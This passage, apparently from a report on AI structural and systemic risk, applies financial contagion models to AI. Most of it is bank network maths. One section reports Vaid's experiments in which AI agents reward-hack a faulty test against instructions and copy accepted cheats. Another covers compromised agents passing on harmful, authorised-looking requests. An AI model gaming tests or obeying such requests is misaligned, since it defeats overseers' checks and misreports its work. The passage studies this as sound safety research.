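| Kulveit and colleagues | Systemic | Gradual loss of human influence | Sensible separate choices that add up to harm |
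| AI Act, Article 3(65) | Systemic | Risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose models | Shared exposure along the value chain; a "chain reaction" in Recital 110 |
| Code of Practice | Systemic | Four specified dangers: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation | Speed and compounding effects |
| Digital Services Act | Systemic | Four groups of harms from very large platforms | Rapid spread from user to user |
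| Hacker and colleagues | Systemic | Large, collective harm that may cascade or be irreversible | Contagion and shared exposure |

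## Sorting a concern by how the harm comes about

Texts on AI use "structural" and "systemic" in conflicting ways, so it is safer to sort a concern by how the harm would come about than by its author's label. The first step is to write down both the harm and how it would come about. "Cyberattacks" and "a crash in AI shares" are only triggers. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a list of triggers is not an analysis of systemic risk, because the triggers act through a small set of underlying weaknesses.

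### Four tests

Four questions then sort the concern:

1. Would removing or correcting one actor change the risk much? If not, the risk is structural.
2. Does harm pass from one part of a system to another? If so, there is contagion.
3. Do many parts depend on one thing? If so, there is a shared exposure.
4. Can anyone name the system and say what its failure would look like?

A concern is systemic in the financial sense if it involves contagion or a shared exposure and someone can name the system that would fail. Strictly, that system must be financial, but the reasoning applies by analogy to others, such as a power grid. Whether a concern is structural is a separate question, so a concern can be both or neither. For example, a clerk using a chatbot to forge an invoice is neither, because stopping the clerk stops the harm and no system comes close to failing.

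The test of removing one actor comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe. An actor here is a participant in the situation, such as a developer or a bank. A legislature that can bind every developer at once doesn't count, because if it did, hardly any risk within a country would be structural.

Whether removing one actor reduces the risk depends on how the others respond. Suppose six developers each independently have a 5% chance a year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26.5%. If one developer closes and the rest carry on as before, the chance falls to 22.6%. If the other five hurry to win its customers and their own chances rise to 6% each, the total is 26.6%, so the closure has not reduced the risk. But if one reckless developer has a 20% chance and the other five have 1% each, the risk is not structural, because closing the reckless one cuts the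 total from about 24% to 5%.

The test for contagion is whether one part's failure would harm the next if all the others were sound. The test for a shared exposure is how many parts would fail if their common supplier did, even if they had no dealings with each other. How quickly they could switch suppliers also matters. SUERF's *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a policy note from a European forum on money and finance, lists a lack of substitutes among the main sources of systemic financial risk, alongside common exposures and interconnectedness.

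Contagion and shared exposure need different remedies. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a 2026 monograph by Federal Reserve staff, models a population of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). In the model, dividing the agents into separate groups affects how far a fault can spread but doesn't change the minimum level of systemic risk. Lowering that minimum requires preventing the fault or reducing the shared exposure.

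In 1987, the funds that followed portfolio insurance all sold because they shared a method, without planning to act together. They are a counterexample to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), which treats correlated behaviour as a new risk because people supposedly act alike only on purpose. The test for shared exposure should therefore cover methods as well as software.

Naming the system is the hardest of these tests to apply to AI. Hacker and colleagues report that scholars of the Digital Services Act still ask whether the system in its "systemic" risks is the whole platform, its recommender system, its advertising or the wider digital world. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) draws one possible boundary. It counts a duty as systemic risk assessment only if the harm could disrupt a sector or plausibly lead to a serious AI incident,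 and if the risk comes from the AI systems that the rules govern "rather than from market structure at large". Many structural risks would fall outside that boundary.

### Where the pressure comes from

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, describe two groups of risk that the structural view brings out.

In one group, "AI risks with structural causes", incentives lead capable and well-meaning people to build or use AI dangerously, as when Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake. Researchers who need publications may release models that others use to mass-produce misinformation. Firms and armies may hand decisions to AI step by step because they would otherwise fall behind.

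The other group is "'Non-AI' risks partly caused by AI". In this group, AI changes people's surroundings, and the harm need not involve any AI system. For example, AI may speed up biotechnology that someone later misuses. Someone applying the test of removing one actor can use the two groups to decide whether to look for pressure on the people who make and deploy AI or on people whose situation AI has changed.

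*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) sorts harms into three categories by how they come about. In "antecedent structural causes", a norm or pressure exists before the danger from AI. For example, programmers' habit of publishing their code may spread an unsafe model. In "antecedent AI system causes", the technology comes first and changes society, as recommender systems may have changed politics. In "deleterious feedback loops", causes strengthen one another. For example, companies that fear their rivals release models sooner, governments that fear other governments put more money into AI, and the companies and governments speed each other up.

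*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes such a loop among organisations that ask language models for help with hard decisions. Mistakes in these decisions are difficult to detect, so trust in the models grows and checks on them weaken. Other organisations see the practice spreading and copy it. Pilditch gives evidence of the demand for such help, but the argument for the loop as a whole still needs formal investigation.

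Kilian's categories overlap a good deal. He writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, and he gives racing between developers as an example of both a structural cause and a loop. He admits that the classification is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". In a loop, though, it matters less which cause came first, because weakening either cause slows the loop.

### Whether "structural" is a category at all

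In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objected to the older division of risks into accident and misuse. He wrote that "accident" makes a harm sound unpredictable and "misuse" suggests a villain. He expected harm to come from more ordinary people, who are somewhat selfish and accept a risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He thought that the large majority of existential risk ("x-risk") from AI was structural, like climate change.

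Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, replied that calling a harm "structural" may excuse people more than calling it an "accident" does. People blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas a problem with "the structure" sounds like nobody's fault. Krueger thought this was a good point, but answered that the word "accident" makes people think developers only need to be more careful, even though incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

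Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, wanted to keep a word for harm that the people who switched on an AI did not want, because newcomers tend to assume that every warning is about people who intend harm. But he agreed that accident and misuse do not cover every case. He imagined a war in which the generals on each side tell their AI to win, and the two AIs obey and together kill everyone.

In later comments under the post co-written with Whittlestone, Clarke wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture of all three. One could call a harm structural when it is "mostly" due to incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means, and Clarke had come to find the abstraction confusing and largely unnecessary.

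The Uber crash is hard to sort because the engineers bore some blame but also acted under pressure. Clarke's three causes are also incomplete. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which draws on three past technological disasters, an organisation's own routines can gradually lead it towards failure without negligence or malice, even when it completes every safety process.

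Mixed causes complicate other classifications too. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, put mass unemployment under "systemic risks" and racing under "risk amplifiers", which make all the other risks worse. They warn that most real risks combine several causes.

Clarke and Whittlestone's original post already contained a reply to the objection. They presented structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse, and not as a fixed list. On this view it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk is structural. That rules out Krueger's claim of a "large majority", although he recommended their post as a primer. But one can still ask how much changing incentives would reduce a risk, compared with other remedies, without drawing a boundary between categories.

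The reply seems right, but if people can view any risk structurally, calling one "structural" tells us very little. The test of removing one actor makes the label more informative, because one actor's behaviour makes a large difference to many risks. But the test's result is a matter of degree, and it is uncertain. Dagon, another commenter on Krueger's post, made the related point that blame depends on what would have happened in hypothetical worlds and is close to impossible to establish.

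Rough categories can also help people find remedies. A commenter called zeshen compared AI with guns, where safety procedures prevent accidental shootings, laws and security help against school shootings, and better relations between countries prevent wars. Krueger rejected the comparison, but the point about remedies doesn't depend on it.

### Four cases

The table applies the tests to four concerns. "Structural" in the last column means that changing one actor would do little.

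| Concern | Would correcting one actor help much? | Does harm pass on? | Do many depend on one thing? | Is there a named system that could fail? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race to release models | Usually not | Pressure does; damage need not | Not because of the race | No | Structural |
| Hundreds of banks use one model | The provider, yes; one bank, no | Yes, through forced sales and lost funding | Yes | Yes: banks stop lending | Systemic, and partly structural |
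| AI makes nuclear forces easier to find | Little, unless rivals can verify the change | Yes, through escalation | No | Yes: deterrence fails and war follows | Structural; systemic only by analogy |
| People gradually lose jobs to AI | No | Somewhat, through lower spending | Not in the relevant sense | No clear point of failure | Structural |

**Racing developers.** One developer's early release makes its rivals hurry, and this pressure can spread without any developer failing. The useful lesson from finance therefore concerns competitive laxity, in which firms gain business by being less careful than their rivals. International capital standards limit this among banks by setting a minimum for all of them. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes safety requirements for AI developers that tighten when capabilities rise fastest, partly to reduce the pressure to race. Such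 rules would not stop an organisation from drifting towards failure through its own routines.

**Banks with one model.** Banks that share one model are a larger version of the forty lenders, and the financial toolkit fits this case well. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that common technologies and providers are deepening the links across the financial system. One technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to European Central Bank research reported in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

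As with the forty lenders, an error in the model itself is not structural. But suppose the banks run AI agents that all move money at the first sign of trouble. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England thinks this could drain deposits faster than firms and regulators can respond, even if every agent works as intended. Correcting one agent would then change little, and the risk would be both structural and systemic. The Bank considers the use of such agents in systemically important functions still limited.

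**Nuclear forces.** Few actors are involved, so one state's restraint could matter a great deal, but rivals may not believe in it. Kilian notes that even a suspected ability to destroy an enemy's weapons could upset deterrence, so a state that secretly gave up its search for submarines would reassure nobody. This concern passes the test of naming a system, but financial tools still fit it poorly because a larger capital reserve can absorb a bank's losses but not those of a nuclear war.

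**Lost jobs.** One employer who keeps its staff barely changes the total number of jobs lost. Many employers may use the same model, but the test looks for dependence that causes harm when the model fails, and these jobs disappear when it works. Mendonca and Baily (2026), in *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement*, consider job loss a deeper problem than AI's danger to the financial system, which they call manageable. They propose retraining and help from employers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, likewise assigns problems of market structure and distribution to competition policy, labour protections and governance, because safeguards built into models cannot solve them.

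Job losses could still become systemic in another way. If many people lost their incomes in the same year and stopped paying their mortgages, banks would share an exposure to those households. It is better to put that concern through the tests separately, because a bank supervisor can act on the mortgages without power over the labour market.

### What a financial tool needs

A financial tool will work on a concern only if the system is bounded, the exposure is measurable and an authority is able to act. Sorting the concern by how the harm comes about does not establish whether these conditions are met.

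A system is bounded if someone can say what belongs to it. Banks need licences, so a supervisor knows which banks to examine and can ask what each owes the others. Hacker and colleagues contrast financial markets, which are fairly well defined, with AI, where the connections are more opaque. Gradual job loss has no such boundary, because it can affect almost any employer.

An exposure is measurable if someone can estimate how much would go wrong after a given failure. Mendonca and Baily note that regulators can value a bank's assets and test them against a bad scenario, whereas AI systems rest on training data, model weights and computing capacity. As a substitute for capital reserves, they suggest requiring AI providers to show that customers could switch to a backup. Dependence is easier to measure. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026),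 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI models, but that figure does not measure how much lending would stop if those models failed.

Mehta has proposed a measure for the systems that developers use internally, called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing used to train the model, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the sector. A model with a C of 10²⁶ operations, an A of 0.5 and an R of 0.2 scores 10²⁵. A model that its developer has sealed off completely would score zero, so Mehta sets a minimum R for highly capable models.

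The score could help a regulator decide which of two models needs more testing, but unlike a bank's exposure in euros, it doesn't estimate a loss. It can also fall without the model becoming safer, because A and R shrink when rival systems become more autonomous or more widely used.

The authority must be able to change what firms do. In the United States, Mehta would give the work to the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but neither can compel developers to report AI incidents. No authority stands above states, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead list what states would need for a shared norm: a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, a way to monitor them and a credible way to punish violations. Monitoring would be difficult in the case of submarines, because states that hide their own will not readily let others monitor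 how they search for foreign ones.

British regulators have come closest to meeting all three conditions for the banks' shared model. *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (Financial Conduct Authority, 2026) announced oversight of four cloud and technology companies from 13 July 2026. This oversight covers only resilience, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). It is better suited to a service that stops than to a model that keeps running and misjudges loans. Banks remain responsible for checking what they buy, but in a survey by the regulators, only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of AI systems from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for their own.

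An authority with enough power can also make a shared exposure worse. The IMF's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) advises central banks to avoid policies that implicitly favour a small set of approved AI providers, because such policies would lead more firms to depend on the same providers.

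## Tracing how one failure spreads to others

A supervisor who finds that harm can pass from one firm to another still has to estimate how far it will spread. For debts between banks, economists have had a standard method since 2001. It requires a list of how much each bank owes the others, and it expresses the result as an amount of money.

### A rule for who gets paid

A bank in trouble cannot tell what it can pay until it knows what other banks will pay it, and they may be waiting to find out the same thing. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, dealt with this by working out all the payments together. Under their rule, each bank pays the smaller of two amounts: what it owes, and what it has, including what others pay it. In symbols:

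pᵢ = min(Lᵢ, cᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ pⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the total that bank i pays, Lᵢ is the total it owes, and cᵢ is the value of its outside assets, such as mortgages and cash. aⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debts that j owes to bank i. *Held-to-Maturity Accounting* (2026) still uses this method and lists its assumptions: no bank pays more than it has, lenders are paid before owners, and if a bank cannot pay in full, each lender receives the same fraction of its claim.

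Suppose bank A owes 100 million euros to bank B, B owes 90 million to bank C, and C owes 80 million to depositors. Their outside assets are 100, 20 and 30 million, so all three can pay. Then A's assets fall to 40 million.

| Bank | Outside assets | Receives | Owes | Pays | Left for its owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 10 |

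B fails although nothing has happened to its own investments. C survives with 10 million to spare. But if C had started with 15 million in outside assets, it would have had 75 million to pay debts of 80 million and would have failed too.

A's assets lost 60 million. B's owners bear 30 million of that whether or not C survives. If C survives, its owners bear the other 30 million. If it fails, they lose 25 million and the depositors lose 5 million. The total is the same in both cases. Jackson and Pernoud (2020) point out in *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* that a cascade like this redistributes the first loss without adding to it.

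Bankruptcy costs change that, because lawyers, delays and hurried sales use up assets. If every failure in the example destroys 10 million euros, A pays only 30 million. B then has 50 million and pays 40. C now has 70 million, including its original 30 million of outside assets, and fails as well. Its depositors get back 60 of their 80 million. The total loss grows from 60 to 90 million.

In practice debts often run in circles, so there is no first bank to start from. Eisenberg and Noe's procedure starts by assuming that everyone pays in full. It calculates what each bank could then pay, puts those amounts back into the rule, and repeats. Payments can only fall from one round to the next and cannot go below zero, so they settle. In the version without bankruptcy costs, only one set of payments satisfies the rule as long as every bank's debts lead, directly or through other banks, to somebody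 outside the banking system.

Two banks that owe each other 100 million euros and have no other assets do not meet that condition. Both could pay in full or both could pay nothing, and the accounts would balance either way. Bankruptcy costs can also make more than one outcome possible. Jackson and Pernoud treat a jump from a good outcome to a bad one as a separate type of systemic risk, because a loss of trust can cause it without any fall in the value of what banks own.

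The 2008 crisis only partly resembled the chain from A to C. In their survey *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Glasserman and Young (2015) identify the insurer AIG as the closest match. AIG had guaranteed pools of mortgages and other assets for several large banks, and the US government gave it the money to pay them. But most of the guarantees had probably not fallen due. AIG ran out of cash because the banks demanded collateral as the assets lost value.

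When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, a money market fund that held its debt had to close. Investors then pulled their savings out of similar funds that held none of that debt, in something like a run. Glasserman and Young think that lost confidence is one of the most important ways in which links between firms amplify a crisis. Later economists have added it to the model, along with forced sales, but the original rule counts only missed payments, so on its own it tends to show a crisis stopping too early.

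### Dense links and the size of the shock

More links between banks could ease a crisis or worsen it. *Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) models four regions where bank customers withdraw money at different times. Banks in each region keep deposits at banks in other regions and draw on them when their own customers want cash. This works only while there is enough cash in total, because the deposits move cash between regions without creating any.

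When cash runs short everywhere, each bank tries to withdraw its deposits from other banks before it sells long-term investments at a loss. If every region is linked to every other, a crisis in one region causes each of the others a small loss and may end there. If regions are linked only to their neighbours, those neighbours take the whole loss, may fail, and then pass trouble on to their own neighbours. Allen and Gale concluded that the fully linked system was safer.

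Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found that this holds only for small shocks. Suppose five banks each have capital of 10 million euros, owe other banks 60 million in total and are owed the same amount. Each must pay its depositors before it pays other banks. One bank then loses either 45 or 60 million. The table applies the payment rule to three ways of arranging the debts, assuming no bankruptcy costs.

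| How the banks are linked | Failures after a loss of 45 | Depositors lose | Failures after a loss of 60 | Depositors lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a ring, each owing one neighbour | 4 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Each owing all the others equally | 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| In separate groups of two and three, with the loss in the smaller group | 2 | 25 | 2 | 40 |

In the fully linked system, a loss of 45 million uses up the first bank's 10 million of capital and leaves 35 million for its four creditors. Each loses 8.75 million and survives. After a loss of 60 million, each creditor must absorb 12.5 million, more than its capital, so all four fail.

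Suppose one of n fully linked banks, each with capital w, loses X. Its own capital absorbs w, and its n − 1 creditors share the remaining X − w. They fail if (X − w)/(n − 1) > w, which simplifies to X > nw. So the fully linked system goes from the safest arrangement to one of the most fragile when the loss exceeds the banks' combined capital, here 50 million.

Splitting the banks into groups saves three of them from the larger loss, but depositors then lose 40 million instead of 10 million. Acemoglu and colleagues judge a network by how many banks fail, because in their model a failed bank has to abandon projects that would have paid off later. A government that insures deposits might instead judge it by how much depositors lose.

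The size of each debt matters as well as the pattern. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that increasing every debt between banks by the same proportion makes the system more fragile, whatever the pattern. International rules now limit a bank's exposure to any other bank to 25% of its capital, or 15% between the banks that matter most to the global system. In the fully linked example, every bank has lent each of the others 15 million euros, one and a half times its capital. Under the 25% limit, it could have lent each of them at most 2.5 million, and no single failure could have ruined it. Glasserman and Young note that this kind of limit prevents the collapse of the whole network. A regulator can enforce it on a bank without knowing what other banks have lent one another.

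### Banks as an ecosystem

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England suggested in 2009 that dense financial networks might be "robust-yet-fragile", absorbing shocks up to a point and spreading them beyond it. In 2011 he and the ecologist Robert May compared banking systems with ecosystems in an article in *Nature*. May had shown in the 1970s that model ecosystems with random links become less likely to settle down after a disturbance as they gain species and links. Haldane and May argued for larger reserves, more variety among banks and barriers between parts of the system. Glasserman and Young report that the two also found that higher connectivity can make crises rarer but more severe.

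The comparison has weaknesses. A fish cannot change its diet in anticipation of its prey dying out, whereas banks choose whom to lend to and stop lending when they are afraid. Links mapped in a calm year may therefore disappear in a crisis. Banks also know that governments rescue banks in trouble.

A more technical objection is that the same map of links can be safe or dangerous depending on how effects pass along them. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that if effects pass in simple proportion, good and bad shocks cancel out and a ring is as stable as any other evenly balanced network. Debt doesn't work this way, because a lender gets no more than it is owed when the borrower does well but can lose everything when the borrower fails. Glasserman and Young likewise found no convincing evidence that the usual measures of a network's shape predict financial stability, and suggested that measures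 designed for other uses may not suit banks.

Ecology was still a useful source of ideas, since models built on debt also support the case for barriers, but its numbers don't carry over reliably to finance. Models of banks can likewise suggest ideas about AI, but their estimates can't be relied on there until someone finds out what passes between AI systems and by what rule.

### Algorithms that react to one another

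Trouble can also spread between firms that owe each other nothing. In the first week of August 2007, several hedge funds that traded by algorithm needed cash, perhaps because of losses on mortgage securities. They sold US shares, which were the easiest assets to sell. According to Glasserman and Young, algorithms at other funds reacted by selling too, and losses spread from one type of trading strategy to the next for a few days.

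A similar process took minutes in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which the US securities and futures regulators later reconstructed. At 2:32 pm, when investors were already nervous, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time.

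High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts. They soon wanted to sell them and began passing them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price was falling, and there were hardly any other buyers.

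At 2:45 pm the futures exchange's safeguard stopped trading for five seconds, after which the futures price steadied and began to recover. Many individual shares kept trading at absurd prices until about 3 pm, some for a cent and others for $100,000. A British trader later admitted to manipulating the market, including on that day, by placing orders he meant to cancel. Economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

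The selling program followed its instruction correctly, but that instruction was safe only if trading volume showed how many real buyers there were, and because of the other programs, it didn't. The safeguard could work because all these futures trades went through one exchange. AI agents that deal with each other across many companies have no single point where someone can stop them all.

### A threshold for outbreaks among AI agents

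Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve borrowed from the study of epidemics to model how failures spread between AI agents in their August 2026 monograph, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In the model, an attacker or a fault compromises one agent, and the compromise can then spread to any agent that shares, say, a password or a software tool with the first. If each agent has links to c others on average and the compromise crosses each link with probability q, the branching ratio β = cq is roughly the number of further agents that each compromised agent infects.

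How far a failure spreads depends on whether β is above or below 1. If each agent is linked to ten others and a failure has an 8% chance of passing along each link, β is 0.8 and outbreaks die out after a few agents. If the chance is 20%, β is 2 and an outbreak can reach about 80% of all agents. The point where β equals 1 is called the percolation threshold, a term from the study of how liquids seep through porous material.

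The 80% figure comes from solving an equation for S, the share of agents that a large outbreak reaches. An agent escapes only if none of its neighbours passes on the compromise. With many agents and random links, the probability of that is e^(−βS), so S = 1 − e^(−βS). For β = 2, the solution is about 0.80. At that value of β, a single compromised agent fails to start a large outbreak about one time in five.

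Dividing the agents into isolated groups of equal size limits how far an outbreak spreads. With β at 2, four groups cut its reach from 80% of all agents to 20%, and sixteen groups cut it to 5%. These figures assume that the outbreak starts in only one group. An attacker who gets into every group at once can do as much damage as if the agents were not divided.

Nagaraj and Lee then add a route that has no counterpart in the payment rule. A compromised agent can ask another agent to do something harmful and make the request look authorised. If each agent can message c′ others and a request succeeds with probability p, the branching ratio becomes cq + c′p. Suppose the technical links contribute 0.8 and these requests contribute 0.4. Neither would sustain an outbreak alone, but together they give 1.2, and an outbreak could reach 31% of the agents. A company that had checked only its passwords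 and tools would count only the 0.8 and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

That sum assumes that an agent talked into something can also pass on the technical compromise. If it can only pass on the request, a large outbreak is possible only when at least one of the two routes exceeds 1 by itself, so the example stays below the threshold. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers to illustrate the mathematics and did not draw them from data on real agents. They also assume that agents are linked at random, but a real system may have a coordinator that instructs hundreds of other agents, and outbreaks take hold more easily in networks with such hubs.

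In the banking models, a bank's capital absorbs part of a loss, so less of it reaches the next bank, and extra links can help by dividing the loss among more creditors. In this model, the hundredth infected agent is as infectious as the first, so extra links only raise β. The finding that dense networks absorb small shocks therefore does not apply to AI agents in this model, but the case for barriers still does.

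### Cheating that spreads by example

An agent can also pick up a bad habit by seeing another agent's work, without being attacked or asked to adopt it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The habit was reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

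Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that returned the answer needed to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test.

Among agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions, labelled "accepted" if the code had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when the file was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions about counting code as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

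Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, this time without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

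The team experiments are stronger evidence of copying than the gap between 44% and 2%, because Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat and changed one feature at a time. The gap alone does not prove copying, since some problems may have led more agents to cheat than others. Vaid also found that agents cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail.

Cheats spread even when a reviewer caught them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. They could still see working code in the file. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%.

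Warnings worked better if they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the file, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning from an honest agent in the team's chat, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. Once the system had labelled the cheat as accepted, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

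These results make it hard to choose a value for the probability in a percolation model, because the chance that cheating passed from one agent to another depended on the model and on a label, a warning or a single sentence of instructions. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In another 2026 study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this ranking may not hold for other tasks.

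It is also unclear how long the habit lasts. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat during their first problem, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results show that cheating can spread quickly under these conditions, but not how often it starts in ordinary use.

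Agents may be less likely to follow each other in other settings. Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models took the place of finance professionals in a trading game. The models relied on their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the humans, and were less likely to follow the crowd. They followed it more when they were instructed to maximise profit.

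### What a map of AI dependencies would need

A loan contract records the amount and the two parties, but Glasserman and Young report that even regulators rarely have a full view of the network of debts between financial firms. They add that when the US authorities rescued AIG, they had an incomplete picture of its debts.

Researchers often know only each bank's total borrowing from other banks and total lending to them, so they estimate how much each bank owes each of the others. In the simplest method, they assume that if one bank owes 30% of all debts between banks and another is owed 20%, the first owes the second 30% × 20%, or 6%, of the total. This spreads lending as evenly as possible, so every bank appears to be linked to every other, although real lending is much more concentrated. Since a fully linked system is the safest one when shocks are small, the estimate can make contagion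 look less likely than it is.

Anyone tracing how a failure could spread between AI systems usually has no totals to start from. A company may know which suppliers it pays, and so what would stop if one of them failed. It is less likely to have a list of the agents that share a password, read the same files or can send each other instructions. Nagaraj and Lee write that no existing process for managing model risk measures which agents may address which others.

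Such a list would still lack a common unit. A supervisor can add up loan losses in euros and compare the total with a bank's capital, for instance in a stress test. In an outbreak, AI agents might leak medical records, delete a database and send money to the wrong account. Nagaraj and Lee refuse to add different kinds of harm and set a separate limit for each. Some harms also cannot be undone, so no reserve can absorb them as capital absorbs a bank's losses.

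Records of past incidents may not show how failures spread. If many agents fail in the same week, they may have shared a fault, infected one another or reacted to one another, and the total number of failures looks the same in each case. Nagaraj and Lee suggest changing which agents can communicate and observing whether the failures change.

AI developers are better placed than bank supervisors to trace how one failure spreads. Nobody can run a banking crisis twelve times with different links between the banks, but Vaid could do that with networks of 256 agents. A company could test its own agents in the same way before giving them access to customers' accounts. It could not easily include other companies' agents, and nobody yet has the authority to make every company take part.

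## Measuring how far many users depend on the same few models

The forty lenders that use the same model owe each other nothing, so a map of the links between firms would not reveal the danger. To measure a shared exposure like this, a supervisor has to estimate how likely firms are to fail at the same time. That likelihood can rise even as each firm becomes safer.

### Safer banks that fail together

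Banks usually reduce their risk by diversifying, or spreading their money over many kinds of loans and securities. In *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, Wagner (2010) showed that diversification lowers each bank's chance of failure but makes systemic crises more likely.

Suppose two banks each have loans of 100 million euros and capital of 20 million. One lends only to farms and the other only to hotels. In any year, each kind of loan has an 8% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 60%, and the losses on farm and hotel loans are independent. Either loss is larger than the bank's capital, so each bank has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1%.

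The banks then swap half their loans. If one kind of loan loses 30% and the other loses nothing, each bank now loses 15 million and survives. The banks fail only if at least one kind loses 60% or both lose 30%, and the chance of that is (1 − 0.98²) + 0.08², or 4.6%. Each bank has more than halved its risk of failure. But the two now hold the same loans and can only fail together, so the chance of both failing has risen from 1% to 4.6%.

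With these numbers, the swap is worthwhile only if a double failure does less than five times the damage of a single one. A double failure may well do more damage than that, because no healthy bank remains to take over the customers. Wagner found that when systemic crises bring extra costs, full diversification is no longer desirable, and the best amount of diversification may be very low.

Mortgage securities had a similar effect before 2008. Financial firms pooled home loans from across the United States and sold claims on the pools to investors, including banks. A bank in Ohio that sold its local mortgages and bought these securities depended less on employers in Ohio. But it depended on house prices across the country, as did every other holder. When prices fell nationwide, the holders took losses at the same time.

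Banks may also prefer investments that do well or badly at the same time as other banks' investments. In the model in *A theory of systemic risk and design of prudential bank regulation* (Acharya, 2009), two conditions combine to create this incentive. One bank's failure harms the banks that survive, and limited liability means that a failed bank's owners lose no more than they invested. Rules based only on each bank's own risk do not remove the incentive and can strengthen it. Acharya proposes regulating each bank on its joint risk with other banks as well as its own risk.

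### The arithmetic of joint failure

Take 100 firms that each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. On average one fails per year, whether or not the failures are related. The relationship between them affects how far a single year can depart from that average. If K is the number of failures, n the number of firms, p each firm's chance of failing and ρ the correlation between any two firms' failures, then

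Var(K) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, is the square root of this variance.

| Correlation (ρ) | Average failures per year | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 0.99 | about 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 | about 7 |
| 1 (always coincide) | 1 | 99 | about 10 |

If 100 firms each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and their failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about one in 13 million. If they always fail together, the chance that all 100 fail in a given year is 1%. A supervisor of the second group would have an 82% chance of seeing no failures in twenty years. A long period without failures is therefore poor evidence that a system with a large shared exposure is safe.

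### A firm's share in joint losses

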